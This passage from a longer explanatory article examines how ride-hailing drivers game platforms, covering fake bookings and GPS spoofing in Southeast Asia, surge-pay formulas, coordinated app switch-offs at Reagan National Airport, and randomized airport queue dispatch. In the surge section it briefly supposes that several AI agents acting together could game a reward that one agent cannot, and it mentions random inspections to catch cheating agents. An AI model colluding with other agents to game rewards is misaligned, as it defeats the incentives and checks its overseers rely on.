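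Grab's later claims are also hard to compare. It told Momentum Works in early 2019 that fraud was below 1 percent across the region. In May it described 1 percent as a target for all its markets, and said that Singapore was already below it. This was a percentage of the value of transactions, so the percentage of trips that were fraudulent could be much higher if fakers prefer cheap trips. Grab, like Uber in China, could count only the fraud it found. Foo said there had been many arguments inside the company about fighting fraud when that would reduce the value of its recorded sales.

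### Why drivers cheated

BINUS Business School's *Fictional Order in Indonesian Ride Hailing Services* gives a common explanation for fake orders. According to the case study, they appeared after companies lowered fares, abolished minimum payments and began to assess drivers' performance, requiring them to complete 70 percent of orders to get a daily bonus. The case study gives no data to support this sequence, and the sequence at Gojek was different.

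*Worker Unrest and Contentious Labor Practice of Ride-Hailing Services in Indonesia* (Nastiti, 2017) lists the changes by date. Gojek paid drivers $0.30 per kilometre in early 2015, $0.25 from August, $0.23 from November and $0.15 from January 2016. It introduced the performance rules in August 2016. Gojek had suspended thousands of drivers for alleged fake bookings by December 2015, before both the largest pay cut and the performance rules. Rappler put the number suspended at 7,000. Many of the drivers denied the allegation.

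Fake orders paid well in 2015 because Gojek subsidised fares. Passengers paid a flat Rp 10,000 for any ride under 25 kilometres, and the company covered the rest. At about Rp 3,000 per kilometre, a driver who booked a 20-kilometre trip from a second phone could spend Rp 10,000 to collect Rp 60,000, before petrol and commission. A driver quoted in Coconuts' *Are some Go-Jek drivers scamming the company by making fake orders?* estimated that a cheat could make Rp 4 million a week this way, about what an honest driver made in a month. That would take about 80 trips of 20 kilometres, or well over 200 kilometres of riding a day, which may help explain the appeal of faking a phone's location.

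Nastiti's table shows that by early 2016, passengers paid the same $0.15 per kilometre that drivers received, so drivers could no longer profit just by booking themselves, except through promotions. The pay cut that supposedly drove them to cheat had removed one of their best reasons to do so. But it also made them depend more on bonuses, and faking trips to earn those was still profitable.

The Yogyakarta interviews support a narrower version of the explanation. One driver, a father of three, told Mustika and Savirani that he couldn't earn enough with one account. With two, he made Rp 700,000 a day, almost double what he had made before, by working from dawn until 10 p.m. A woman whose husband was a parking attendant used two accounts during the pandemic to collect two daily bonuses of Rp 65,000. Both drivers served real customers, and switched off one account while serving a customer on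 the other. They still broke the rules, and the platform paid bonuses it hadn't intended to pay.

These drivers had good reason to present themselves sympathetically, and the researchers did some of the interviews in 2020, after pay had fallen further. Low pay also can't explain why some drivers cheated and others didn't. In a survey of 300 drivers reported in Tempo's *Online Taxi Drivers` Income Drops 50 Percent according to Survey* (2018), 72.3 percent said they earned less than when they started. Berly Martawardaya of INDEF blamed weak detection and said drivers wanted the bonus without the work and weren't afraid of getting caught. Wahyudi and Sumaryono's four interviews pointed to both need and opportunity, along with character, religiosity, education, friends and the excuses people make to themselves.

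The rules do explain how people cheated. An app that cancels bookings without penalty is useful only if drivers are normally penalized for cancelling. False locations became more useful when Gojek stopped letting drivers wait in one place for bookings and expected them to roam. One driver told Rappler that faking a location wasn't wrong, because the bookings were real. In Coconuts' *Go-Jek drivers fired for using fake GPS threaten 5,000-strong protest in Jakarta* (2018), the leader of a group of suspended drivers complained that Gojek told drivers to wait in alleyways and gave them no shelters near customers. He also mentioned the long hours they needed to hit their targets.

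A shelter or an easier target might have kept some of those drivers from cheating, but it would have done little to stop someone making Rp 10 million a day, more than twice Jakarta's monthly minimum wage in 2022.

### What honest drivers lost

Drivers waiting at the mall lost passengers to drivers who faked their location there. They also received the fakers' orders by mistake, as honest drivers in China had. In Yogyakarta, such a mistake could lower the standing of a driver's account and lose the driver future orders.

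Ignasius Yoesrandewanto, a Gojek motorcycle driver in Jakarta, once got a request to deliver a locomotive. He told the South China Morning Post that he received two or three fake orders in 24 hours and had to cancel them. To earn Gojek's maximum daily bonus of Rp 200,000, he had to complete at least 60 percent of his bookings. If three out of ten were fake, he could miss only one of the other seven. Grab required drivers to cancel fewer than 10 percent, so a driver who cancelled one fake order in ten would fail. He still wanted Gojek to block requests to send a refrigerator by motorcycle, but he said he was getting fewer fake orders since the companies had tightened their security.

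Grab changed its scoring in June 2018 to protect drivers from fake bookings. Fake passengers usually cancelled within 30 seconds, so Grab stopped counting those cancellations against the driver. It also stopped counting trips that a driver cancelled because the passenger didn't show up. Neither change required Grab to identify the fake passengers. But to excuse a no-show, Grab has to know that the driver went to the pickup, and it normally checks this using the location of the driver's phone.

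## Surge pay: choosing trips, switching off together and a new formula

Drivers can also raise their earnings by accepting only the trips that pay well for the time they take, without faking a location or inventing a passenger. This is legal, but passengers wait while drivers turn down their requests, and drivers who accept every trip end up with more of the ones others refused.

Surge makes picking trips more profitable, since a driver who takes the wrong trip can miss the rest of the surge. For years, platforms paid drivers for surge by multiplying the ordinary fare. In *Driver Surge Pricing* (2021), Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that this can reward drivers for refusing short trips, and their work informed Uber's switch to a flat amount. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and the University of Southern California.

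### A multiple or a flat amount

Let $\tau$ be the length of a trip in minutes and $m_1$ the ordinary pay per minute. Under multiplicative surge, the driver gets a higher rate $m_2$ for the whole trip:

$$w(\tau) = m_2\tau.$$

Under additive surge, the driver gets ordinary pay plus a fixed amount $a$, whatever the length of the trip:

$$w(\tau) = m_1\tau + a.$$

The driver's map shows the first kind as a multiple, such as 1.6x, and the second as a sum of money, such as $7.80. Both kinds depend on whether there is a surge when the trip begins. A driver who starts a trip during a surge keeps the surge pay even if the surge ends a minute later.

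Suppose ordinary pay is 50 cents a minute, surge doubles it for the first 20 minutes of an hour, and the driver never has to wait for a request. Two 10-minute trips during the surge earn $20, and ordinary work in the remaining 40 minutes earns another $20, for a total of $40. A single 60-minute trip earns $60, because the double pay continues for 40 minutes after the surge ends. A driver who gets a request for a short trip may therefore do better to refuse it and hope for a long one.

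A flat $10 per surge trip has the opposite effect. Two short trips now earn $15 each, which brings the total for the hour to $50, while the long trip earns only $40. The driver would rather refuse the long trip, because it pays the $10 only once.

| Surge pay | Two 10-minute trips, then ordinary work | One 60-minute trip |
|---|---|---|
| Double pay for the whole trip | $40 | $60 |
| Flat $10 per trip | $50 | $40 |
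| Double pay only while surge lasts | $40 | $40 |

The rule in the last row gives the driver no reason to prefer either kind of trip. But a platform can't quote that pay in advance, because it doesn't know when the surge will end. It can only estimate how much of the surge a trip will use up, which is roughly what Garg and Nazerzadeh's solution does.

### Pay that makes every trip worth accepting

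Their model has one driver, who wants the highest average earnings per hour over the long run, counting unpaid waiting time in the hours. The market switches at random between ordinary conditions and surge, and requests arrive at random. The driver knows how long each trip will take and what it will pay before deciding whether to accept it. In general, a rule is incentive compatible when a participant does best by behaving as the designer wants. Garg and Nazerzadeh call a pay rule incentive compatible if the driver earns the most by accepting every request.

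If there were never any surge, paying the same rate for every minute of driving would be enough to stop drivers from picking and choosing trips. A driver who refused a 5-minute trip and held out for a 30-minute one would earn no more per minute on the road, and would spend longer waiting. The platform could also add a small flat amount to each trip without giving drivers a reason to refuse any, as long as it was no more than they would earn by driving for the length of an average wait. At 50 cents a minute and an average wait of five minutes, that limit is $2.50.

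When surge comes and goes, multiplicative pay can give drivers a reason to refuse trips. Garg and Nazerzadeh proved that a driver's best strategy can be to refuse trips below a certain length during surge and trips above a certain length at other times. A short trip may use up what is left of the surge, and a long trip outside surge may make the driver miss the next one.

For trips that begin during surge, their incentive compatible pay has the form

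$$w_2(\tau) = m\tau + z\,q(\tau),$$

where $m$ and $z$ are amounts that the platform chooses within certain limits, and $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the market is back to ordinary conditions when the trip ends. If surges begin at rate $\lambda_{12}$ and end at rate $\lambda_{21}$, that probability is

$$q(\tau) = \frac{\lambda_{21}}{\lambda_{12}+\lambda_{21}}\left[1-e^{-(\lambda_{12}+\lambda_{21})\tau}\right].$$

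In one example, a surge lasts 15 minutes on average and the ordinary periods between surges last an hour. The probability that a trip starting in a surge ends in an ordinary period is then 45 percent for a 10-minute trip, 73 percent for a 30-minute trip and 79 percent for a 60-minute trip. It rises quickly at first and then slowly, because the surge has probably ended after half an hour.

So $z\,q(\tau)$, the part of the pay that compensates for lost surge time, is about 1.8 times as large for an hour-long trip as for a 10-minute one. Multiplicative surge makes the extra pay six times as large for the longer trip, and additive surge makes it the same for both trips. Compared with incentive compatible pay, multiplicative surge therefore underpays short trips and overpays long ones, while additive surge does the opposite.

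Pay for ordinary trips is harder to fix. A platform can pay more for the long ones to make up for a surge the driver might miss. But if it wants surge driving to pay far more than ordinary driving, no formula for ordinary trips will make accepting all of them the best strategy, because drivers will earn more by waiting for the surge.

Platforms have often hidden the destination until the driver reaches the passenger, to stop drivers from picking trips. Some drivers respond by phoning ahead to ask, or by cancelling on arrival. Incentive compatible pay would make the secrecy unnecessary, since the driver in the model knows the length of the trip and still accepts it. Such pay has become more useful as platforms tell drivers more. By January 2020, Uber was showing drivers in California the destination and estimated pay with each request.

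### How well the flat amount works

Uber's formula is simpler than the incentive compatible one, so Garg and Nazerzadeh calculated when each simple kind of surge would lead a driver to accept every surge trip. Additive surge worked under more of the conditions that platforms usually face, where surges are short and infrequent and a driver completes only one or two trips in each. Multiplicative surge did better when surges were long, because a short trip was then unlikely to use up the surge. Additive surge failed when surge was extremely lucrative, because drivers then earned more by refusing long trips and collecting the flat amount more often.

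They also tested the idea on data from RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas that paid multiplicative surge. The data covered 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers between February and April 2017. For each trip, they looked for another driver who was free nearby when the request came in. They estimated what accepting the trip was worth from the difference between the two drivers' earnings over the next 90 minutes.

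Under the pay RideAustin actually used, long trips became more valuable as surge rose, but short trips did not. Even when surge was high, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. Garg and Nazerzadeh then recalculated pay using flat amounts that would have cost the company the same in total at each level of surge. With this change, both short and long trips became more valuable as surge rose, and the value of short trips at high surge increased by about $15 an hour.

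This simulation assumed that drivers would have taken the same trips under the new formula, which is a significant limitation in a study of how pay changes what drivers accept. It still shows that multiplicative surge undervalued short trips on a real platform, where surge had many levels and drivers weren't paid for driving to the pickup.

Not all drivers welcomed the flat amount. In *Big Changes coming to Uber Surge Pricing for Drivers*, a drivers' forum discussion, one driver recalled a 4.9 surge that turned a $10 fare into $49. Some expected the new amount to be only $1.50 or $2 a trip. The complaint is reasonable. A rule that pays more for short trips without costing the platform more has to pay less for long ones, and drivers who were good at getting long surge trips would lose the most.

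In California, Uber switched from the new formula back to a multiplier, as The Rideshare Guy reported. About a year later it returned to a dollar amount, saying that it was changing its prices back to encourage more ride requests. Uber's *How surge pricing works* now lists three possibilities, depending on the city: a multiplier, an additional amount, or an upfront fare that already includes the surge.

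### Switching off at Reagan National Airport

In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, a driver can choose which trips to take but cannot influence when surge begins. *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a May 2019 report by the Washington television station WJLA, describes drivers who triggered surges themselves. Between 120 and 150 Uber and Lyft drivers would gather in a parking lot outside the airport, sometimes for hours, to wait for the busy evening period. Several times a night, they switched off their apps together for a minute or two. With no drivers showing as available, the companies' software raised the price, and the drivers switched their apps back on to collect it.

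The drivers timed the switch-off to flight arrivals. One driver told the station that "five minutes before, we turn all our apps off." The driver said surge then rose by $10, $12 or sometimes $19 (Youn and Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*, ABC News). Another driver watched the price on a different app and told everyone when to come back, according to Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing*, which put the increase at $5 to $19.

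These are large increases for such trips. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) lists Uber's Washington rates from the same summer. At those rates, a five-mile, 15-minute ride from the airport cost the passenger about $15.70 without surge, so an extra $10 raised the fare by nearly two-thirds.

Uber was probably already using the flat amount, because the drivers quoted surge in dollars before they knew their destinations, and a multiplier would have added a different sum to each trip. The dates fit too. In March 2016, Uber still expressed surge in Washington as a multiple, capped at 3.9 times the base fare during a Metro shutdown, according to Fortune's *Here's What Uber and Lyft Are Doing During D.C.'s Historic Metro Shutdown* (2016). By 2018, Uber had published answers to drivers' questions about its "new surge". This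 isn't proof, because the driver watching the price may have been looking at passenger fares for a particular destination, which would be in dollars under either formula.

Drivers were already trying to cause surges before the flat amount was introduced. *Uber Drivers Hacking the System to Cause Surge Pricing* (Schneier, 2017) describes a study of drivers in London and New York who logged off together. One wrote on a forum, "Guys, stay logged off until surge." Lior Zalmanson of the University of Haifa, whose team studied drivers in 2016 and 2017, told ABC News that some had also tried to create surges by agreeing online to avoid certain areas.

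Uber's price estimates at Reagan National suggest that the practice continued after the television report. Schröder and colleagues recorded the estimates in June 2019. On the evening of June 4, surge rose to about $10 every 30 to 40 minutes and stayed up for around 20 minutes each time. The number of seats on arriving planes explained little of this pattern, with a correlation of only 0.31 at the best-fitting delay. The peaks were the same height because Uber had capped surge at the airport in response to the reports.

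But the fare records don't show which drivers were offline, and a 20-minute surge is much longer than the minute or two WJLA described. Drivers may have stayed offline longer, or the price may have taken time to fall after they returned. The researchers found similar patterns in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai, but had no drivers' accounts from those cities to confirm the cause.

### One driver and a group

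A pay rule can be incentive compatible for each driver and still fail against several drivers acting together. Let $s^{*}$ be the behaviour that the platform wants from everyone, and let $u_i$ be what driver $i$ earns. The rule is incentive compatible for individuals if, for every driver $i$ and every alternative $s_i$,

$$u_i(s_i, s^{*}_{-i}) \le u_i(s^{*}),$$

where $s^{*}_{-i}$ means that all the other drivers behave as the platform wants. To resist groups as well, it must leave no group $G$ with a joint plan $s_G$ that makes every member better off:

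$$u_i(s_G, s^{*}_{-G}) > u_i(s^{*}) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } G.$$

Garg and Nazerzadeh's result concerns only the individual condition, and only the choice of which trips to accept. Their model assumes that surges start and end by chance, regardless of what the driver does. This is reasonable for one driver among thousands in a city, but 130 drivers in one parking lot may be nearly all the drivers available at that airport, and they can start a surge by switching off together.

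Choosing better values for $m$ and $z$ wouldn't solve this, because a group of drivers that can cause a surge has a reason to do so as long as surge pays more than ordinary driving. Similarly, several AI agents acting together may be able to game a reward that one agent cannot game alone.

Drivers who agree to switch off together may each gain by breaking the agreement. A driver who secretly stays online while the others switch off can take a passenger at the higher price without competition. If everyone reasons this way, nobody switches off and there is no surge.

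Schröder and colleagues worked out when this argument holds, using a game with two drivers. Between them, the drivers can expect $D$ passengers on average, where $D$ is between 1 and 2. If $S$ drivers are online and $S$ is less than $D$, surge adds

$$s_{\max}\,\frac{D-S}{D}$$

to the fare, where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible surge. Drivers who have switched off can return and accept a passenger before the price falls. If only one switches off, the driver who stayed online is sure of a passenger, and the other gets one only if there is a second.

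The table applies their rules to an ordinary fare of $15 and a maximum surge of $10. It gives each driver's expected earnings from one round.

| Average passengers | Both stay on | Stays on while the other is off | Switches off while the other is on | Both switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $9.00 | $16.67 | $3.33 | $15.00 |
| 1.5 | $11.25 | $18.33 | $9.17 | $18.75 |
| 1.8 | $13.50 | $19.44 | $15.56 | $22.50 |

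With 1.2 passengers, a driver whose partner has switched off earns more by breaking the agreement and staying on ($16.67) than by switching off too ($15). Both therefore stay on and earn $9 each instead of $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it protects passengers because the drivers don't trust each other to switch off.

With 1.5 passengers, a driver who trusts the other to switch off should do the same, since switching off then earns $18.75 rather than $18.33, and should stay on otherwise. With 1.8 passengers, switching off is better whatever the other driver does. There are nearly enough passengers for both, so staying online to get one first gains little and keeps the price down.

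When both drivers stay online, the group condition fails in every row. The individual condition holds with 1.2 or 1.5 passengers but fails with 1.8.

The drivers told WJLA that they switched off together every night, even though a lot with 130 waiting drivers ought to be closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because drivers far outnumber passengers at most moments. The agreement may have lasted partly because a large group can survive a few cheats. A driver who stays online takes one passenger and leaves, and the rest can carry on. The same people also waited in the same lot for hours, which would have made it easier to build trust and to recognise anyone who kept breaking the agreement, though the news reports don't mention any punishment.

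Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers and got short, repeated surges much like those at the airport. But they programmed the drivers to maximise the group's profit, so the simulation can't explain why real drivers would resist the temptation to stay online.

### What the drivers and the companies said

The drivers said they did it because of low pay. One told WJLA that Uber was "defrauding all these people by taking 35-40 percent," and others agreed on camera. A spokeswoman for the Independent Drivers Guild said that app drivers in Washington made as little as $5 an hour, according to Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app* (2019). Lyft replied that most of its drivers averaged $20 an hour. These figures may be closer than they look, because it is unclear whether either one includes waiting time or subtracts petrol and wear on the car. A driver who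 waits an hour for a half-hour trip that pays $15 makes $30 an hour if only driving time counts, but $10 an hour if the wait counts too.

Drive United, an informal drivers' union, said that drivers were working together "within Uber and Lyft's terms". But Lyft said that the practice violated its guidelines, that drivers could lose their accounts for it, and that the company was discussing the matter with the airport. Uber said that the behaviour was not widespread or allowed, and that it had technical safeguards against it. Under Uber's rules, any attempt to game the system counts as fraud.

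This is a difficult case under the narrower definition of fraud, which requires false information. A driver whose app is off is unavailable through the app, even if the car is parked beside the terminal and the driver plans to switch it back on in two minutes. On May 8, about a week before the report, Uber and Lyft drivers around the world had switched off their apps for some or all of the day in a public strike over pay and conditions. In both cases, the company's records would show drivers going offline together. One reader of Schneier's blog suggested calling the shorter switch-off a "micro-strike".

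But a strike usually puts pressure on an employer, and here passengers who had just got off a plane paid much of the cost. The platform may have paid some of it too. According to Uber's *Find out about improvements to Surge*, under its newer system a driver can sometimes earn the extra amount while the passenger pays the same fare.

Low pay is a plausible motive, but higher pay would not necessarily have removed the incentive to switch off together. Suppose the ordinary fare in the two-driver game rises from $15 to $25, with 1.5 passengers on average and the same maximum surge. A driver who stays on while the other switches off earns $28.33, compared with $26.25 for keeping the agreement, so the agreement becomes harder to maintain. Two drivers who trust each other still do better by switching off, because they would earn $18.75 each if both stayed on.

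### Making the signal harder to control

The cap at Reagan National limited what drivers could gain from each surge, but if the June price patterns came from drivers switching off, about $10 was evidently still enough to attract them. Schröder and colleagues argue that a cap can even backfire when high prices put many passengers off. Without a cap, drivers who switch off then risk returning to find that the passengers have gone, and a cap reduces that risk.

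Suppose each extra dollar deters 4 percent of the original passengers, and two drivers have 1.8 passengers between them at the ordinary fare of $15. If they switch off and surge rises by $20, only a fifth of the passengers remain, and each driver expects $6.30 instead of $13.50. If a cap limits surge to $5, four-fifths remain and each expects $14.40, so the cap makes switching off worthwhile.

This is less worrying at Reagan National, where a lookout was watching the price. With the same passengers, drivers earn the most at a $5 surge, so a lookout who knew this would have called everyone back at $5 even without a cap. A cap below $5 would then have reduced the drivers' profit.

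The platform could instead penalize drivers for leaving and returning. Another reader of Schneier's blog proposed temporarily banning drivers who had just logged out. This would stop them from returning after two minutes, but it would also punish drivers who had gone to the toilet or lost their phone signal. Uber told WJLA that natural price rises could be difficult to distinguish from manipulated ones. Zalmanson thought Uber could probably tell them apart, given its machine learning and access to the data.

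Uber could also set surge from predicted demand, such as the number of passengers due to land, instead of the number of drivers online at that moment. In NPR's *Uber plans to kill surge pricing* (2016), Jeff Schneider of Uber's Advanced Technology Center described a related plan to predict demand well enough to get drivers there in advance, so that surge "never even has to happen". Switching off for two minutes would not change a price based on the flight schedule. But the price would respond less to a real shortage that nobody had predicted. And if Uber trained its forecasts on past shortages, it would have to remove the ones that drivers had staged. Otherwise, the software might predict a shortage every evening and raise the price before anyone switched off.

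## Airport queues and the use of chance

A driver waiting at an airport, acting alone, can also earn more by turning trips down. Uber used to offer each airport trip to the nearest driver, and cars crowded around the terminals, according to Vice's *The new system Uber is implementing at airports has some drivers worried*. *Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* (Castro, Ma and colleagues, 2021) mentions a similar problem at Amazon, whose delivery drivers reportedly hung their phones in trees near Whole Foods shops to seem closer to the next order.

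Uber and Lyft then moved to virtual first-in, first-out (FIFO) queues. A driver joins by entering a waiting area, and the app offers each trip to whoever has waited longest, then to the next driver if the first declines. Under Uber's *Airport regulations* for one American airport, parking closer to the terminal gives a driver no advantage.

The queue created a new problem, because drivers at the head of it could refuse short trips and wait for long ones. A short trip from O'Hare airport in Chicago pays about $10 to $20, and a long one about $60. At busy times, the driver at the head of the queue gets another offer within seconds of declining one, so the driver loses almost nothing by holding out for a long trip. But each refusal adds about 10 seconds to the rider's wait. After 12 drivers have refused a trip downtown, two minutes have passed, and the rider will probably cancel before the trip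 is offered to drivers further back who would have taken it.

A platform could try to fix this by changing pay, as Uber did with surge. But tripling short fares to match the long ones would deter riders, and platforms can't cut the pay for long trips below their set rates per minute and mile. Castro and colleagues therefore kept pay the same and changed which drivers get each offer.

### When a driver stops declining

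In the model, riders and drivers arrive at steady rates. A trip to destination $i$ is worth $w_i$ more to the driver than leaving the airport in an empty car, and each minute of waiting costs the driver $c$. Drivers know their place in line and what a trip is worth before they accept or decline it. They can decline as often as they like without losing their place, and they can also rejoin the line at the back or leave. A rider cancels after $P$ refusals.

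A driver who could take a trip worth $w_j$ now should hold out for one worth $w_i$ only if the expected wait is shorter than

$$\frac{w_i - w_j}{c}.$$

Suppose drivers value their time at $20 an hour, or 33 cents a minute, and every 10 minutes riders request an average of one trip worth $30, one worth $20 and two worth $15. By the formula, a driver should wait up to 30 extra minutes for a $30 trip instead of a $20 one.

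| Place in line | Expected value of holding out | Trips worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26.67 | $30 |
| 2 | $23.33 | $30 |
| 3 | $20.00 | $30, $20 |
| 4 | $18.33 | $30, $20 |
| 5 | $16.67 | $30, $20 |
| 6 | $15.00 | all |

The first driver in line expects a $30 trip within 10 minutes, a wait that costs $3.33, so he turns down a $20 trip. The third driver expects to wait 30 minutes for a $30 trip, at a cost of $10, so he may as well take the $20 trip. Behind him, the line moves up every five minutes instead of every ten, because the $20 trips are now being taken too. The sixth driver is the first who would accept a $15 trip.

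If riders cancel after two refusals, the first two drivers turn down every $20 and $15 request, and those requests never reach the drivers behind them. Three out of four riders don't get a car, even though there are drivers in the queue willing to take them.

For a larger airport, Castro and colleagues calculate the place $n_i$ at which drivers start accepting trip $i$ from the more valuable trips and the rate $\mu_j$ at which riders request each of them:

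$$n_i = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j<i}(w_j - w_i)\,\mu_j.$$

### Four ways to offer the same trips

In one of their examples, riders request one $75 trip, six $25 trips and three $15 trips each minute, and cancel after two refusals. Eight drivers arrive each minute, and their time is again worth $20 an hour. By the formula, drivers start accepting $25 trips at 150th place in the queue and $15 trips at 360th.

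Under strict first-come, first-served order, only the $75 trips take place. Drivers keep joining the queue until the wait reaches 225 minutes, which costs them $75, so they end up no better off than if they had left without a passenger.

Direct dispatch sends $75 requests to the head of the queue, but starts offering $25 trips at 150th place and $15 trips at 360th. Drivers that far back accept because the trip lets them skip the rest of the line. This works well in the model, but Castro and colleagues expect drivers to find it unfair. At Midway, Chicago's other large airport, a driver near the front who wanted a trip back downtown would never get one, because those trips would all go to drivers who had arrived later.

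Under fully random dispatch, every driver in the queue is equally likely to be offered each request. Drivers complete as many trips as under direct dispatch, but their earnings depend heavily on luck. One driver may wait five minutes for a $75 trip while another waits two hours for a $15 trip.

Castro and colleagues recommend randomized FIFO, which divides the queue into groups. The app first offers a request to a random driver in the group nearest the front. If that driver declines, the app offers it to a random driver in the next group. In the example, the first group is just the driver at the head of the queue, and the second runs from 180th to 360th place. The driver at the head takes only $75 trips, and the second group takes the others.

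| Rule | Trips per minute | Drivers in queue | Average wait for a trip | Average net earnings | Variance of net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 1 | 225 | 225 minutes | $0 | 0 |
| Direct dispatch | 8 | 360 | 45 minutes | $15 | 0 |
| Fully random | 8 | 360 | 45 minutes | $15 | about 500 |
| Random within groups | 8 | 360 | 45 minutes | $15 | 75 |

Net earnings here are the value of the trip minus the cost of waiting. Dividing the queue into groups reduces the standard deviation of net earnings from more than $22 to less than $9. The queue is longer under the three better rules, but it moves eight times as fast.

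### Why refusing no longer pays

Random dispatch makes the next offer slower to arrive, whereas random inspections of drivers or AI agents are meant to catch cheating. With 360 drivers and fully random dispatch, each driver can expect a $75 offer once every six hours, and waiting that long costs $120. A driver who refuses a $15 trip and holds out for either of the better ones will wait about 51 minutes, at a cost of $17, for a trip worth $32 on average. That leaves $15, the same as the refused trip.

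Random dispatch within groups keeps this effect and also gives the best trips to the drivers who have waited longest. At $20 an hour, a 30-minute wait costs a driver $10. A driver in the second group gets a $25 offer about that often, so refusing a $15 trip to wait for a $25 one leaves $15, the same as accepting. A driver in 180th place who waits three hours to reach the head of the queue gives up $60 for a $75 trip, which also leaves $15.

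Castro and colleagues proved that, for any set of trip values and arrival rates, a platform can choose the groups so that no driver gains by behaving differently while the others carry on as before. Drivers then complete as many trips as they would if they accepted everything. The platform also gets the highest net revenue possible under any rule that shows drivers the trip details and doesn't penalize refusals. Net revenue is what the trips earn minus what it costs the platform to have drivers waiting instead of working elsewhere.

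The proof assumes that arrival rates stay constant, that all drivers value their time equally, and that the platform knows these numbers. It also assumes that the queue has already settled at its normal length, which may rarely happen at an airport because planes land in bursts. The result proved for direct dispatch is stronger because it holds at any queue length.

The exact ties at $15 also make the design sensitive to mistakes. If drivers valued their time at $10 an hour instead of $20, the driver in 180th place would expect $45 from holding out for a $75 trip and would refuse a $25 one, so the platform would have to move the groups further back.

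In *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists*, Leshno (2022) found a different benefit of chance in waiting lists generally. Waiting times act like prices, but they fluctuate, which leads people to take the wrong item. A simple randomized policy can reduce these mismatches.

### Simulating O'Hare

Castro and colleagues also simulated the rules with public data from the City of Chicago on 4.53 million trips from O'Hare between November 2018 and March 2020. They set requests at 12 a minute, about the rate of completed trips on weekday evenings, and assumed that riders cancel after 12 refusals. They then varied the number of drivers.

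When drivers were scarce, all the rules did about equally well, because everyone could get a good trip without much waiting. As more drivers arrived, the number of trips under strict order soon stopped rising, and drivers' average net earnings fell to zero. Under the other rules, drivers kept completing trips. With 10 drivers arriving each minute, strict order matched the other rules only if riders would tolerate more than 100 refusals, or a wait of over 15 minutes.

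When more drivers than riders came to the airport, no rule could raise drivers' net earnings above zero. Drivers keep joining a queue as long as it pays better than leaving, so any improvement attracts more of them until the gain disappears.

About 43 percent of the trips in the data had no recorded destination area, partly because the city doesn't give one for trips that end outside Chicago, so the simulation left them out. Castro and colleagues argue that including the long suburban trips would make strict order look even worse, which is plausible, since drivers hold out for those trips. The data also didn't identify drivers, so the $20 an hour is an assumption. The simulation calculates what self-interested drivers would do under each rule, but nobody tested the rules on real drivers.

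### Penalties for declining

Uber has often punished refusals instead. At Cerro Moreno airport in Chile, a driver who doesn't accept a request loses their place in line, according to Uber's *Pickups at Aeropuerto*. The American rules take away the place only after several missed requests in a row. In Hong Kong, Uber's *Airport Queue* (2026) warns that drivers who repeatedly reject trips at the front may be moved to the back after a reminder. Uber also compensates drivers there for short trips by returning them to the front of the line after they take a passenger to Chek Lap Kok, the airport's island.

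The harsher approach can hurt drivers who have already waited a long time. At Manchester Airport, Uber used to let drivers stay at the front of the queue until they accepted a trip, but later limited how many offers they could decline. DM News' *Uber Introduces New Queue System at Manchester Airport, Limiting Driver Offers* reported that some drivers waited up to five hours, got an offer of about £10, and had to take it or start again at the back.

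One argument for penalties is that the freedom to refuse trips lowers drivers' own earnings. In the example with eight drivers a minute, they would average $30 each if everyone took the first trip offered and nobody queued, but they average at most $15 when they can hold out for a better trip. Waiting improves a driver's own chance of a $75 trip but doesn't increase the number of those trips.

But sending drivers to the back of the queue can't recover that loss. Castro and colleagues showed that a rule with this penalty can't beat randomized FIFO on completed trips, net revenue or drivers' total earnings. Going to the back hurts only when the queue is long, so a penalty that shortened the queue would become less effective. The penalty can still improve on strict order without penalties. A platform could stop refusals altogether by never sending another offer to a driver who declines one,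 but then drivers who had waited two hours would have to accept whatever came up.

Another proposal is to serve the newest arrival first, so that drivers lose priority as they wait. This would seem unfair, and drivers could easily game it by going offline and coming back as the newest arrival.

Surveys of how often drivers refuse trips are hard to interpret when platforms punish refusals. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (Tu, Khaloei and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 200 drivers in the waiting area at Seattle's airport in 2021. The drivers said they had rejected an average of 5.9 percent of requests in the past week, but they rejected 24 percent of the hypothetical requests in the survey. Their reasons for accepting real trips included timeouts of up to 15 minutes, the risk of losing their accounts and having only about five seconds to decide. They may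 also have underreported their real refusals, because they worried that the companies would use their answers against them.

Uber has since tried a gentler approach in Britain. DM News' *Uber introduces Trip Radar for Manchester Airport PHV waiting area* describes a feature that shows a trip to several queued drivers at once and, if more than one wants it, gives it to the driver nearest the front. At Liverpool, drivers no longer go to the back for declining or ignoring these offers, according to DM News' *Save Time in the Queue with Uber’s Trip Radar*. This can reduce the delay directly, because 12 drivers can refuse at the same time instead of one after another. In the model, strict order works as well as direct dispatch if a request can reach the first willing driver before the rider cancels, so Trip Radar might get the same benefit without chance. But it would have to show the trip to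 enough drivers, and in the example the first one willing to take $15 is 360th in the queue.

### Several accounts in one queue

The theorem covers only one driver changing strategy alone. Drivers who acted together wouldn't necessarily harm riders, since in the example they could double their average earnings by agreeing to accept every trip immediately. But the model assumes fixed pay, and at a real airport, a group that refused low-paying trips together might leave enough riders waiting to trigger surge pricing.

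The model also assumes that everyone waits in the queue. In September 2026, CBS News' *Rideshare drivers say safety, income jeopardized by others idling near O'Hare* reported one driver's complaint that the first-come, first-served system at the airport wasn't being followed. A driver who can fake a phone's location, as many did in Southeast Asia, could join the line from home.

Random dispatch is especially vulnerable to people with several accounts, because each extra account gives them another chance of being picked. With three accounts among the 360 in the example, a driver would get a $75 offer every two hours on average instead of every six. Waiting for one would cost the driver $40 and leave $35, more than twice what an honest driver makes. To prevent this, the platform has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

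## Finding collusion in the data

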